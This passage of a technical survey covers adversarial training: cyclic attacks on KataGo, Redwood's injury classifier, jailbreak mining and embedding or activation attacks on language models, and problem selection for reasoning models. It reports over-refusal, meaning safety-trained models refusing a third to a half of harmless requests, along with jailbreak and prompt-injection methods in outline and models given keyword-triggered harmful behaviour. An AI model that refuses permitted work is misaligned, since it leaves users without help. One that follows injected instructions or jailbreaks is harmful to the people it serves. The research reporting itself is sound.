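Other Go programs share the error. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary plays far too badly to win any games against such programs by ordinary means. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine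 extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Training on the positions that fooled it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it against this cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions of the attack. The original adversary stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired May 2023 network, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

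In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In the table, the earlier adversary is either one the defence was meant to stop or one that had already beaten a similar program. The new adversary was trained against the finished defence.

| Defence | Earlier adversary won | New adversary won | KataGo's visits against the new adversary |
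|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, network of December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| More such positions, network of May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 59% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

The first two rows show a repair followed by a new attack. After an adversary beat the December 2023 network, Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). That was less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, yet the new adversary won 56% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

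The December 2023 network also made a different kind of error. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had counted as captured survives. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, although KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. The attack was much less effective with more search, and training on positions from it reduced its win rate to zero.

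In the third row's experiment, Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the result, and did this nine times. Each defended network quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it also beat the older ones. But the final adversary won 42% of its games when the final network used 65,536 visits. Two adversaries that trained without access to the intermediate networks won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the repeated training made some attacks harder.

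The adversaries in these rounds all captured rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop them all, but what the network learned about one version carried over poorly to the next. Adversarial NLI's annotators also kept finding new examples that fooled retrained models, but the adversary in Go succeeded with small variations on a single idea.

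For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new network reached the level of top professionals but had the same flaw. In one position on a small 11 × 11 board, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, although Black had a won game. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

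### What the repairs did to ordinary strength

The network that went through nine rounds was somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate the difference at 107 points of Elo, the rating system used for Go and chess, and put the defended network at 5,017. The highest rating any human had reached was 3,877, so the defended network was still far stronger than any human player.

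The games against adversaries may not explain the whole drop. To keep the training simple, Tseng and colleagues also used a single set of rules and left out handicap games and several other sources of variety in KataGo's usual self-play. They accepted some loss of strength from the start because robustness was their priority.

The share of training data that came from self-play also mattered. In preliminary trials, networks often became much weaker when that share was 80% or less, and learned to resist the adversary more slowly when it was 95% or more. Tseng and colleagues chose about 90%.

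Wu's fix used far fewer cyclic positions, and KataGo kept improving. At only 64 visits, its estimated rating rose from 3,951 in December 2023 to 3,967 in May 2024. The effect of those positions on its strength is unknown without an otherwise identical network that never trained on them, but ordinary progress outweighed any loss.

Self-play can leave weaknesses that even ordinary opponents can exploit, and training on positions from outside self-play can fix them. Early versions of KataGo handled the difficult Flying Dagger opening badly until Wu added hand-picked positions from it to the training games. The vision transformer was trained without those positions, and it lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the same opening. It won a second game in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

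### Why self-play left the errors in place

In self-play, KataGo's opponent uses the same network, so it makes the same errors. If the network evaluates an endangered ring as safe, neither side tries to capture it, and the search seldom explores the moves that would. The result of the game can then be a misleading label for the position. If the opponent misses a chance to capture the ring and loses, training records the position as good for the ring's owner, even though a competent opponent could have captured it. Starting games from positions where the capture is close makes it easier for the search to find, which corrects the label for those positions.

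Tseng and colleagues found the flaw in two kinds of network, so they consider self-play a likely cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They also found that as the vision transformer and a small convolutional network became stronger during training, both lost more of their games to two cyclic adversaries. This does not prove that the networks became easier to exploit in general, because those adversaries had learned to beat strong networks. An early version of KataGo also resisted an adversary that beat the latest version, but it lost to another adversary trained against that early version.

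The compute needed to find new errors limits how far adversarial training can go. Over the nine rounds, training the defended networks to beat known adversaries took 282 GPU-days, while training new adversaries took 5,114. A network might eventually learn the general rule about rings from a much larger and more varied set of attacks, but nobody has yet shown this for a superhuman Go program.

### Other opponents and other games

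A network could train against many different opponents instead of only its current self, as programs for StarCraft and other games have done. Methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium have beaten professionals at poker and worked for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Both Wang et al. and Tseng et al. suggest trying these approaches in Go, where training might then expose the network to the cyclic attack.

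*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) applies hard example mining to board games. During self-play, it restarts games from positions that the program has not yet mastered, taken from earlier games and from the search. Because it measures difficulty using the results of the program's own games, it would probably miss a position that both sides misjudge in the same way.

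MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for situations in which a program plays badly, and it doesn't need to train an adversary to do so. That could reduce the computation needed to find errors, which took up most of the computation in Go. A related method, MAESTRO, chooses opponents and environments together during training, since an opponent may expose a weakness only in certain settings.

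Repairs have failed in a similar way outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested adversarial retraining as a defence in multi-agent environments, and its robustness collapsed when the attackers retrained and their density changed. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) let the adversary remove some of a program's legal moves, which no Go player can do. Programs trained by self-play on poker and other small games proved brittle, and further training did not restore their performance. In one family of poker games, removing selected moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a game with 5,531.

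## Language models trained on attempts to make them misbehave

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons. People try to get around these refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as part of a story. Training a model on jailbreaks paired with safe answers makes jailbreaks less likely to work.

The loss of accuracy takes a different form here than in image classification. A model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak, just as a classifier that always gives the same answer resists every perturbation. Making a model more robust can therefore lead it to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. It can also lower the model's scores on ordinary tasks, such as answering exam questions.

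### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system to continue stories without injuring any characters. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and proposes a fourth, and a classifier rejects the proposal if it seems to describe a new injury. The model keeps proposing sentences until the classifier accepts one. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a future AI system must never cause, so the researchers aimed to eliminate failures altogether.

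The researchers collected adversarial examples in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples that the classifier wrongly considered safe, in the contractors' opinion.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these into 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote passages to produce another 4,904, using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score.

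Other contractors labelled all the examples. Each classifier trained on the same number of examples, so the adversarial examples replaced ordinary ones. Adversarial examples made up 11% of the final training set.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
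| Injuries missed in ordinary test text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Filtered sentence preferred to an unfiltered one | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Finding failures took about twice as long, and performance on ordinary text did not suffer. The remaining failures were mostly old ones, since examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers.

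The task made it easy to filter strictly without making the stories much worse. Ziegler and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that story quality stayed almost the same, and the filter could reject a quarter of harmless sentences because the other model wrote new ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would leave those users without an answer. The first classifier also left little room for improvement on ordinary text. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that it cut the share of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003%, near the limit of what they could measure.

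In September 2022, Ziegler wrote in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random text. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury.

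Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, without becoming more robust to other attacks. Contractors often repeated tactics that worked, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new tactics. Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline, such as a remark implying that somebody had been killed the day before, so they gave the classifier little training on blatant injuries. The classifier was also small and had not learned its adversarial training data well. Redwood therefore did not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work.

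### Mining the jailbreaks that succeed most often

A chatbot's developers need to know both how many attacks succeed and how many harmless requests the model refuses. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured both after applying hard example mining to jailbreaks. They used two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, which already had safety training. The jailbreaks came from WildJailbreak, a public collection that also contains harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. For each model, the method works as follows:

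1. Let the model answer each of 5,000 jailbreaks 64 times.
2. Have three other models judge whether each answer is harmful, and go by the majority. The share of harmful answers is the jailbreak's difficulty score.
3. Discard jailbreaks that never succeed, because the model already handles them, and those that always succeed, because they leave no safe answer to train on.
4. Pair each remaining jailbreak with one of the model's own safe answers.
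5. Train on the hardest half of these pairs.

About 2,400 jailbreaks remained for each model. Most of them rarely worked, so the hardest half for the larger model included jailbreaks that had succeeded in only about 6 of 64 attempts.

Gupta and colleagues compared the hardest half with a random half of the same pairs. They also trained models on each half mixed one to one with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with an answer in which the model had complied. A control model trained only on plain harmless prompts. Each cell gives the result for the 8-billion-parameter model first and the 3-billion-parameter model second:

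| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% / 11.8% | 32.4% / 17.6% | 4.7% / 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% / 0.9% | 78.6% / 91.4% | 35.7% / 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |
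| Random half, mixed | 7.9% / 6.8% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone stopped nearly all of them, but the models then refused most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks and a third to a half of plain harmless requests. Control models fine-tuned only on plain harmless prompts did not over-refuse in this way, so fine-tuning in itself was not the cause. For the smaller model, this control training also cut successful attacks from 20.1% to 11.8%, so training on jailbreaks accounts for only part of its robustness. However, the control models complied with a separate set of plainly harmful requests more often than the original models did.

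Adding harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks to the training data removed much of the over-refusal, though the models trained on this mix still refused far more harmless requests than the original models did. It also raised the success rate of jailbreaks by 2 to 6 points. Since the models trained on jailbreaks alone stop more attacks, Gupta and colleagues overstate the result when they call the mixed models' tradeoffs strictly better, but most users would probably prefer a mixed model.

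In the mixture, choosing the hardest half instead of a random one cut the attacks that still succeeded by 35% on the larger model and 50% on the smaller one, or about 3 percentage points on each. This gain in robustness came with a loss of capability, because the models also refused 14 to 19 percentage points more of the harmless look-alikes. Without the mixture, the choice of half hardly affected robustness, because almost any selection of jailbreaks taught the models to refuse anything that looked like one.

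The same three judges chose the safe answers for training and decided which attacks on the finished models had succeeded, so any errors the judges share may not show up in the success rates. Gupta and colleagues also mined the jailbreaks only once and did not let an attacker adapt to the finished models, so their results concern robustness to known kinds of jailbreak. They did not test the models' general ability.

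### Hard examples on both sides of the boundary

A small linear classifier shows why harmless look-alikes matter so much. Suppose it refuses a request when this score is above zero:

score = 4 × (visible harm) + 0 × (disguise) − 2

A plainly harmful request has a visible harm of 1. A jailbreak has a disguise of 1, which lowers its visible harm to 0.4, so its score is −0.4 and the classifier answers it.

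Training on a jailbreak raises each weight in proportion to its input. For every 0.4 it adds to the weight on harm, it adds 1 to the weight on disguise and 1 to the constant. Most of the correction therefore makes the model more likely to refuse disguised requests and requests in general. An equally large training step on a harmless look-alike, which has a disguise of 1 and no visible harm, lowers the weight on disguise and the constant by 1 each. After both steps, only the weight on harm has increased, and the other two are unchanged.

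| Request | Score before training | After jailbreaks only | After an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 2.0 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| Jailbreak | −0.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmless look-alike | −2.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Plain harmless | −2.0 | −0.75 | −2.0 |

The third column adds 0.5 to the weight on harm and 1.25 to each of the other two numbers. The classifier refuses jailbreaks by a wide margin, but it also refuses harmless look-alikes. In the last column, the classifier is trained with three times as many steps on jailbreaks, each balanced by a step on a look-alike, and the weight on harm rises from 4 to 5.5. It gets all four answers right, but the margin on the jailbreak is narrow. Similarly, the mixed Llama models let a few more attacks through.

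Plain harmless requests would be a poor substitute for the look-alikes because they have no disguise. Training on them would lower the constant but leave the weight on disguise too high. The classifier needs harmful and harmless examples that are otherwise very similar.

In the Llama experiment, Gupta and colleagues selected only the jailbreaks for difficulty. The larger model already answered the harmless look-alikes more than 80% of the time. Selecting the look-alikes that a model refuses most often might reduce over-refusal further, but they did not try this. They suggest that the random half led to fewer refusals because its wider range of jailbreaks taught the model finer distinctions.

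Redwood's adversarial data contained harmless look-alikes partly by accident. Contractors submitted only passages they believed described an injury, but the labellers disagreed about more than half of the handwritten examples and judged nearly four-fifths of the paraphrases harmless. This may be one reason the injury classifier did not start rejecting ordinary sentences more often.

### Attacks on word embeddings

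A fixed set of jailbreaks soon becomes outdated, but finding new ones during training takes a lot of computation. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) searches for strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request, and each search takes about 2,570 passes through the network. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) instead perturbed the request's embeddings, as FreeLB does. Their method takes 20 passes. R2D2's whole training run needed at least about 300 times as much computation as theirs.

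FreeLB's attack makes the correct answer less likely, whereas this attack makes one particular harmful answer more likely. If x is a harmful request and δ the perturbation the attack finds, their first method, CAT, minimises

−log P(refusal given x + δ) + log P(harmful answer given x + δ) − log P(good answer given an ordinary request)

The first two terms train the model to refuse under attack, and the third preserves its ordinary behaviour. Training uses seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. The second method, CAPO, limits how far the model's preference for refusing can move from the original model's, instead of using ordinary conversations.

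The table shows some of the results. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and in MT-Bench a language model rates conversations out of 10. The last two columns give the success rates of two attacks, one that appends a string of text to the request and one that uses another language model to rewrite it.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless commands answered | Appended text | Rewritten request |
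|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4% | 8.1 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| With CAT | 67.3% | 7.4 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| With CAPO | 67.2% | 7.5 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 6.7 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| With CAT | 50.7% | 5.8 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3% | 7.3 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| With embedding attacks | 56.7% | 5.5 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.7 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

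Training on perturbed embeddings protected models against attacks made of real text, though CAT gave two of the models little or no protection against rewritten requests. The attack tests used 40 harmful requests, so each successful attack adds 2.5 percentage points to the success rate. For R2D2, the paper gives the last figure as 60% in one place and 40% in another.

The gain in robustness came from the attacks, since the same fine-tuning without them did not make the models more robust. The loss of capability may have another cause, since Phi-3-Mini lost 4.1 points on MMLU when fine-tuned without attacks, but only 2.2 with them.

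### An error in measuring usefulness

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers had measured whether such training makes models less useful. Chatbots receive each request inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks it as a message from a user. Researchers used the template when they tested safety but usually left it out of capability tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions. A model could therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on those tests.

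R2D2 had the highest MMLU score of the Zephyr models in the table, but with the template it answered only 17 of 40 harmless commands (42.5%). For example, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. The wording had the same role here as the disguise in the linear classifier above.

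Some of the models trained on embedding attacks had a milder form of the problem. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, R2D2 refused 308, the Zephyr model they trained refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. The standard MMLU scores therefore understate how much adversarial training harmed both R2D2 and the Zephyr model they trained.

### Attacks on internal activations

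An attack can also perturb a network's activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reasoned that deeper layers represent concepts more directly than the input does, so an attack on those layers might trigger a failure even if nobody knows which text would trigger it. This attack is used only for training, and a real adversary cannot change the activations.

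Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on Redwood's injury data and tested it on the passages that Redwood's contractors had written to fool earlier classifiers. Perturbing activations during training scored about 1% better than perturbing embeddings on their summary measure of ordinary and robust performance. In image classification the advantage was much larger, and training on perturbed pixels often made networks more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

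The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to stop producing harmful text and nonsense phrases that they had earlier trained it to produce in response to certain keywords. Perturbing activations worked better than perturbing embeddings against harmful text on one dataset and about equally well on the other. Against the nonsense phrases, each method worked better on one of the two datasets, and both strengthened the unwanted response under some settings. The researchers measured capability by the model's loss on acceptable text and did not test jailbreaks or count refusals.

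Their comparisons suggest that attacking activations during training often reduces ordinary performance less than attacking inputs does, but the method needs more tuning. Results depend heavily on which layer the attack perturbs, and there is no principled way to choose ε because a distance between activations has no obvious meaning.

### Whether larger models gain more

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) reported that larger language models became robust after fewer rounds of adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to models with up to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers mostly studied classifiers, for tasks such as detecting spam, because a classifier's errors are easy to count. The attacks add a short string of text to the input, which doesn't change the correct label because spam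 with a few extra words is still spam.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. For example, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Adversarial training quickly improved robustness at every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or rose.

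Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example takes more computation to find and train on. Larger models therefore have an advantage when adversarial examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them. If larger models were more robust at the start, they kept that lead but did not increase it.

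Robustness to one attack carried over only partly to others. When the attack text moved from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. No model was reliably robust when the attack text moved to the beginning. FAR.AI's first report found that training on random strings protected only the larger models against a stronger attack. In the later experiments, this training helped the smaller models more.

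In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model reads while doing a task for somebody else. The position of these instructions matters because the attacker can put them anywhere in the text. Howe and colleagues did not train assistants against prompt injection, but their results suggest that training on attacks in one position may give little protection against attacks in another.

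Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At every model size they studied, when defenders doubled the computation used for adversarial training, attackers needed more computation to achieve the same success rate, but less than twice as much. So if both sides double their computation, the attacker gains. As models grew, defenders needed less computation relative to attackers, and the researchers think defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues beyond the sizes they tested. Defenders might also benefit from methods of finding adversarial examples that take less computation, such as attacks on a model's internal activations.

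## Reasoning models trained on problems at the limit of their ability

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The program can check a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the correct one, and can check code by running it against tests. It gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so nobody has to write out solutions or judge the steps. However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching brittle, because a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a different format.

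A hard example here is a problem with a low pass rate, meaning that few of the model's attempts succeed. An image classifier can learn from a photograph it always gets wrong, because the label supplies the right answer. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model has to find a right answer itself before training can make that answer more likely, so the choice of problems matters more than in ordinary training.

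### Why a pass rate of one half gives the strongest signal

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With eight attempts, the advantages are:

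| Correct attempts | Average reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none wrong |

If the model solves a problem every time or never, all its advantages are zero, and the comparison gives no signal.

The variance of the reward measures how much the attempts differ. For a problem with pass rate p, the average reward is p. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and its squared distance from the average is then (1 − p)². It fails with probability 1 − p, and the squared distance is then p². The variance is therefore

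p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The last form shows that the variance is greatest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the distance between the current model and an ideally trained one has a lower bound proportional to p(1 − p).

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which enlarges them in groups where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. This doesn't help when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, which is common at low pass rates. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the probability is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 10% and 92% at 1%.

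*Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates that under GRPO, the pass rate p on a problem changes at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). A training step on a problem with a 10% pass rate therefore changes that rate about a fifth as much as a step on a problem at 50%. If the checker makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, the pass rate at which progress is fastest shifts but stays between the extremes of 0% and 100%.

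These results describe progress only on the training problem itself, so researchers have to find out by experiment how much solving it will help with other problems.

### Choosing among existing problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared four ways to choose a tenth of the available problems. They measured each problem's pass rate before training, using five or ten attempts, and then trained on the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth near the median or a random tenth. All four groups had the same number of problems, attempts per problem and training steps. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points:

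| Test | Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Shuffled objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

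GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and the other test, shuffled objects, involves tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems gave the largest gain in every row, but on GSM8K it beat random selection by only 1 to 5 points. The far larger gap between the hardest and easiest problems mostly shows that easy problems are a poor choice. The advantage over random selection was larger on shuffled objects, but a tenth of that training set is only 12 problems.

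The size of the GSM8K gains is also a reason for caution. To gain 39.4 points, Qwen3-14B must have started below 61%, which is low for a model of its size on primary-school problems. Part of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected format.

Pikus and colleagues attribute their result to the share of training steps in which a group contained both right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this share was 34% with the hardest problems and 4% with the easiest. The model soon solved the easy problems every time, while the hard ones kept giving mixed results. This explanation is incomplete, because the medium problems gave mixed results more often than the random ones (25% of steps against 19%) but led to a smaller gain.

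A second comparison divided 1,000 GSM8K problems into those with a pass rate below 25% and the rest. Qwen3-4B reached 84% after training on the first group, 70% after training on the second, and 77% after training on all the problems, so in a run of fixed length the easier problems took up steps that the harder ones could have used. On the shuffled objects task, however, Qwen3-8B did slightly better after training on all 125 problems (84%) than on only the 13 it usually failed (81%).

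Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on a much more difficult competition, AIME 2025, only when trained on the hardest problems. They tested it on 15 of the competition's questions and counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The number solved rose from five to six, which could easily be chance.

Other researchers prefer problems of moderate difficulty. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) removes problems that a weaker model solves too often, then keeps those for which the success rate of the model being trained falls within a set range. It argues that very easy problems cause overfitting and that very hard ones give too little reward. *DARE* (2026) concentrates on problems the model solves about half the time, but includes some easy ones, so that the model does not forget simple skills, and some hard ones. Pikus and colleagues themselves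 cite a method by Sun and colleagues that chooses moderately difficult problems as training proceeds and reaches a target score 25% to 65% sooner than ordinary GRPO.

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "hard". *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) calls a problem hard if all eight attempts fail, in which case the attempts provide no training signal. The hardest tenth of GSM8K is hard only by primary-school standards, and a model that fails most of these problems at first can soon solve some of them. The hardest tenth of a collection of olympiad problems might remain unsolved throughout training.

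A problem with a pass rate of 10% before training may reach 50% halfway through, by which time one that started at 50% may be too easy. Developers who select problems only once, before training, should therefore favour harder ones than developers who reselect as the model improves.

Estimated pass rates can also mislead. Suppose the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and a program that predicts pass rates cannot distinguish the two groups. The program will predict 50% for every problem, though none of them gives any signal. *Goldilocks RL* therefore directly predicts how much the rewards will vary. In supervised training, the RHO-LOSS score addresses a similar difficulty by using a reference model to separate unlearned examples from unlearnable ones.

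### R-Zero: a model that writes problems for its own copy

Selection works only as long as there are suitable problems to select. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model write its own mathematics problems, without any problems or answers from people. They started with two copies of the same model, a Challenger and a Solver. Each round works as follows:

1. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver, whose weights stay fixed, answers each one ten times. Training rewards the Challenger for problems on which about half of the answers agree.
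2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new problems. The Solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
3. The program keeps the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains on these problems with GRPO and gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label.

If q is the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common one, the Challenger's reward is

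1 − 2·|q − 1/2|

A problem receives a reward of 1 if five of the Solver's ten answers match, 0.6 if three or seven match, and 0 if all ten match. The program subtracts a penalty if the problem is worded much like others in the same batch. Because the reward depends on whether the answers agree and not on whether they are correct, a badly worded problem that splits the Solver's answers receives as much as a difficult one.

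The next table gives the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. The third column is a control in which the Solver trained on problems from a Challenger that had no training of its own:

| Model | Before | Untrained Challenger | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
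| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

Every model improved in every round, though the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made most of its gain in the first. Training the Challenger raised that model's score by 3.7 points in round 1 and raised the two OctoThinker models' scores by much less.

Scores also rose on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. According to the project page of *R-Zero*, the smaller Qwen model went from 37.4% to 51.5% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Training on the untrained Challenger's problems was enough to raise the score to 47.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on well-chosen difficulty. The model's overall average, which includes the mathematics score, peaked at 34.9 in round 2 and fell to 34.6 in round 3.

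As the problems became harder, the labels became less reliable. The Solver from round 1 answered 59% of that round's problems correctly but only 47% of those from round 3. Huang and colleagues used two larger language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to check the majority labels for the smaller Qwen model:

| Round | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Labels correct, according to Gemini | Mathematics average |
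|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not given | 42% | 46.5 |

The two checkers disagree by up to 14 points, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both show a steep decline. If the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the Solver gives 12 four times, 15 three times and other answers three times, the label is 12 because it is the most common answer. Training then rewards that mistake and discourages the right answer.

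Huang and colleagues doubt that false labels are the main cause of the fall in round 4. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model continued to improve when only 49% were. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also produce less varied output or amplify its biases.

When a single model played both roles, its score peaked at 47.3 in round 1 and fell to 43.9 by round 4, and its labels were worse throughout. When human-labelled problems were available, training with R-Zero first and on those problems afterwards worked best. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this scored 2.35 points higher than training on the labelled problems alone. Mixing both kinds of problem in one training run helped less.

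### Absolute Zero: running code to check the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoided majority labels by using only problems about short Python programs. One model both proposes and solves these problems, which come in three types:

- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- Given a description and some inputs with their outputs, write the program.

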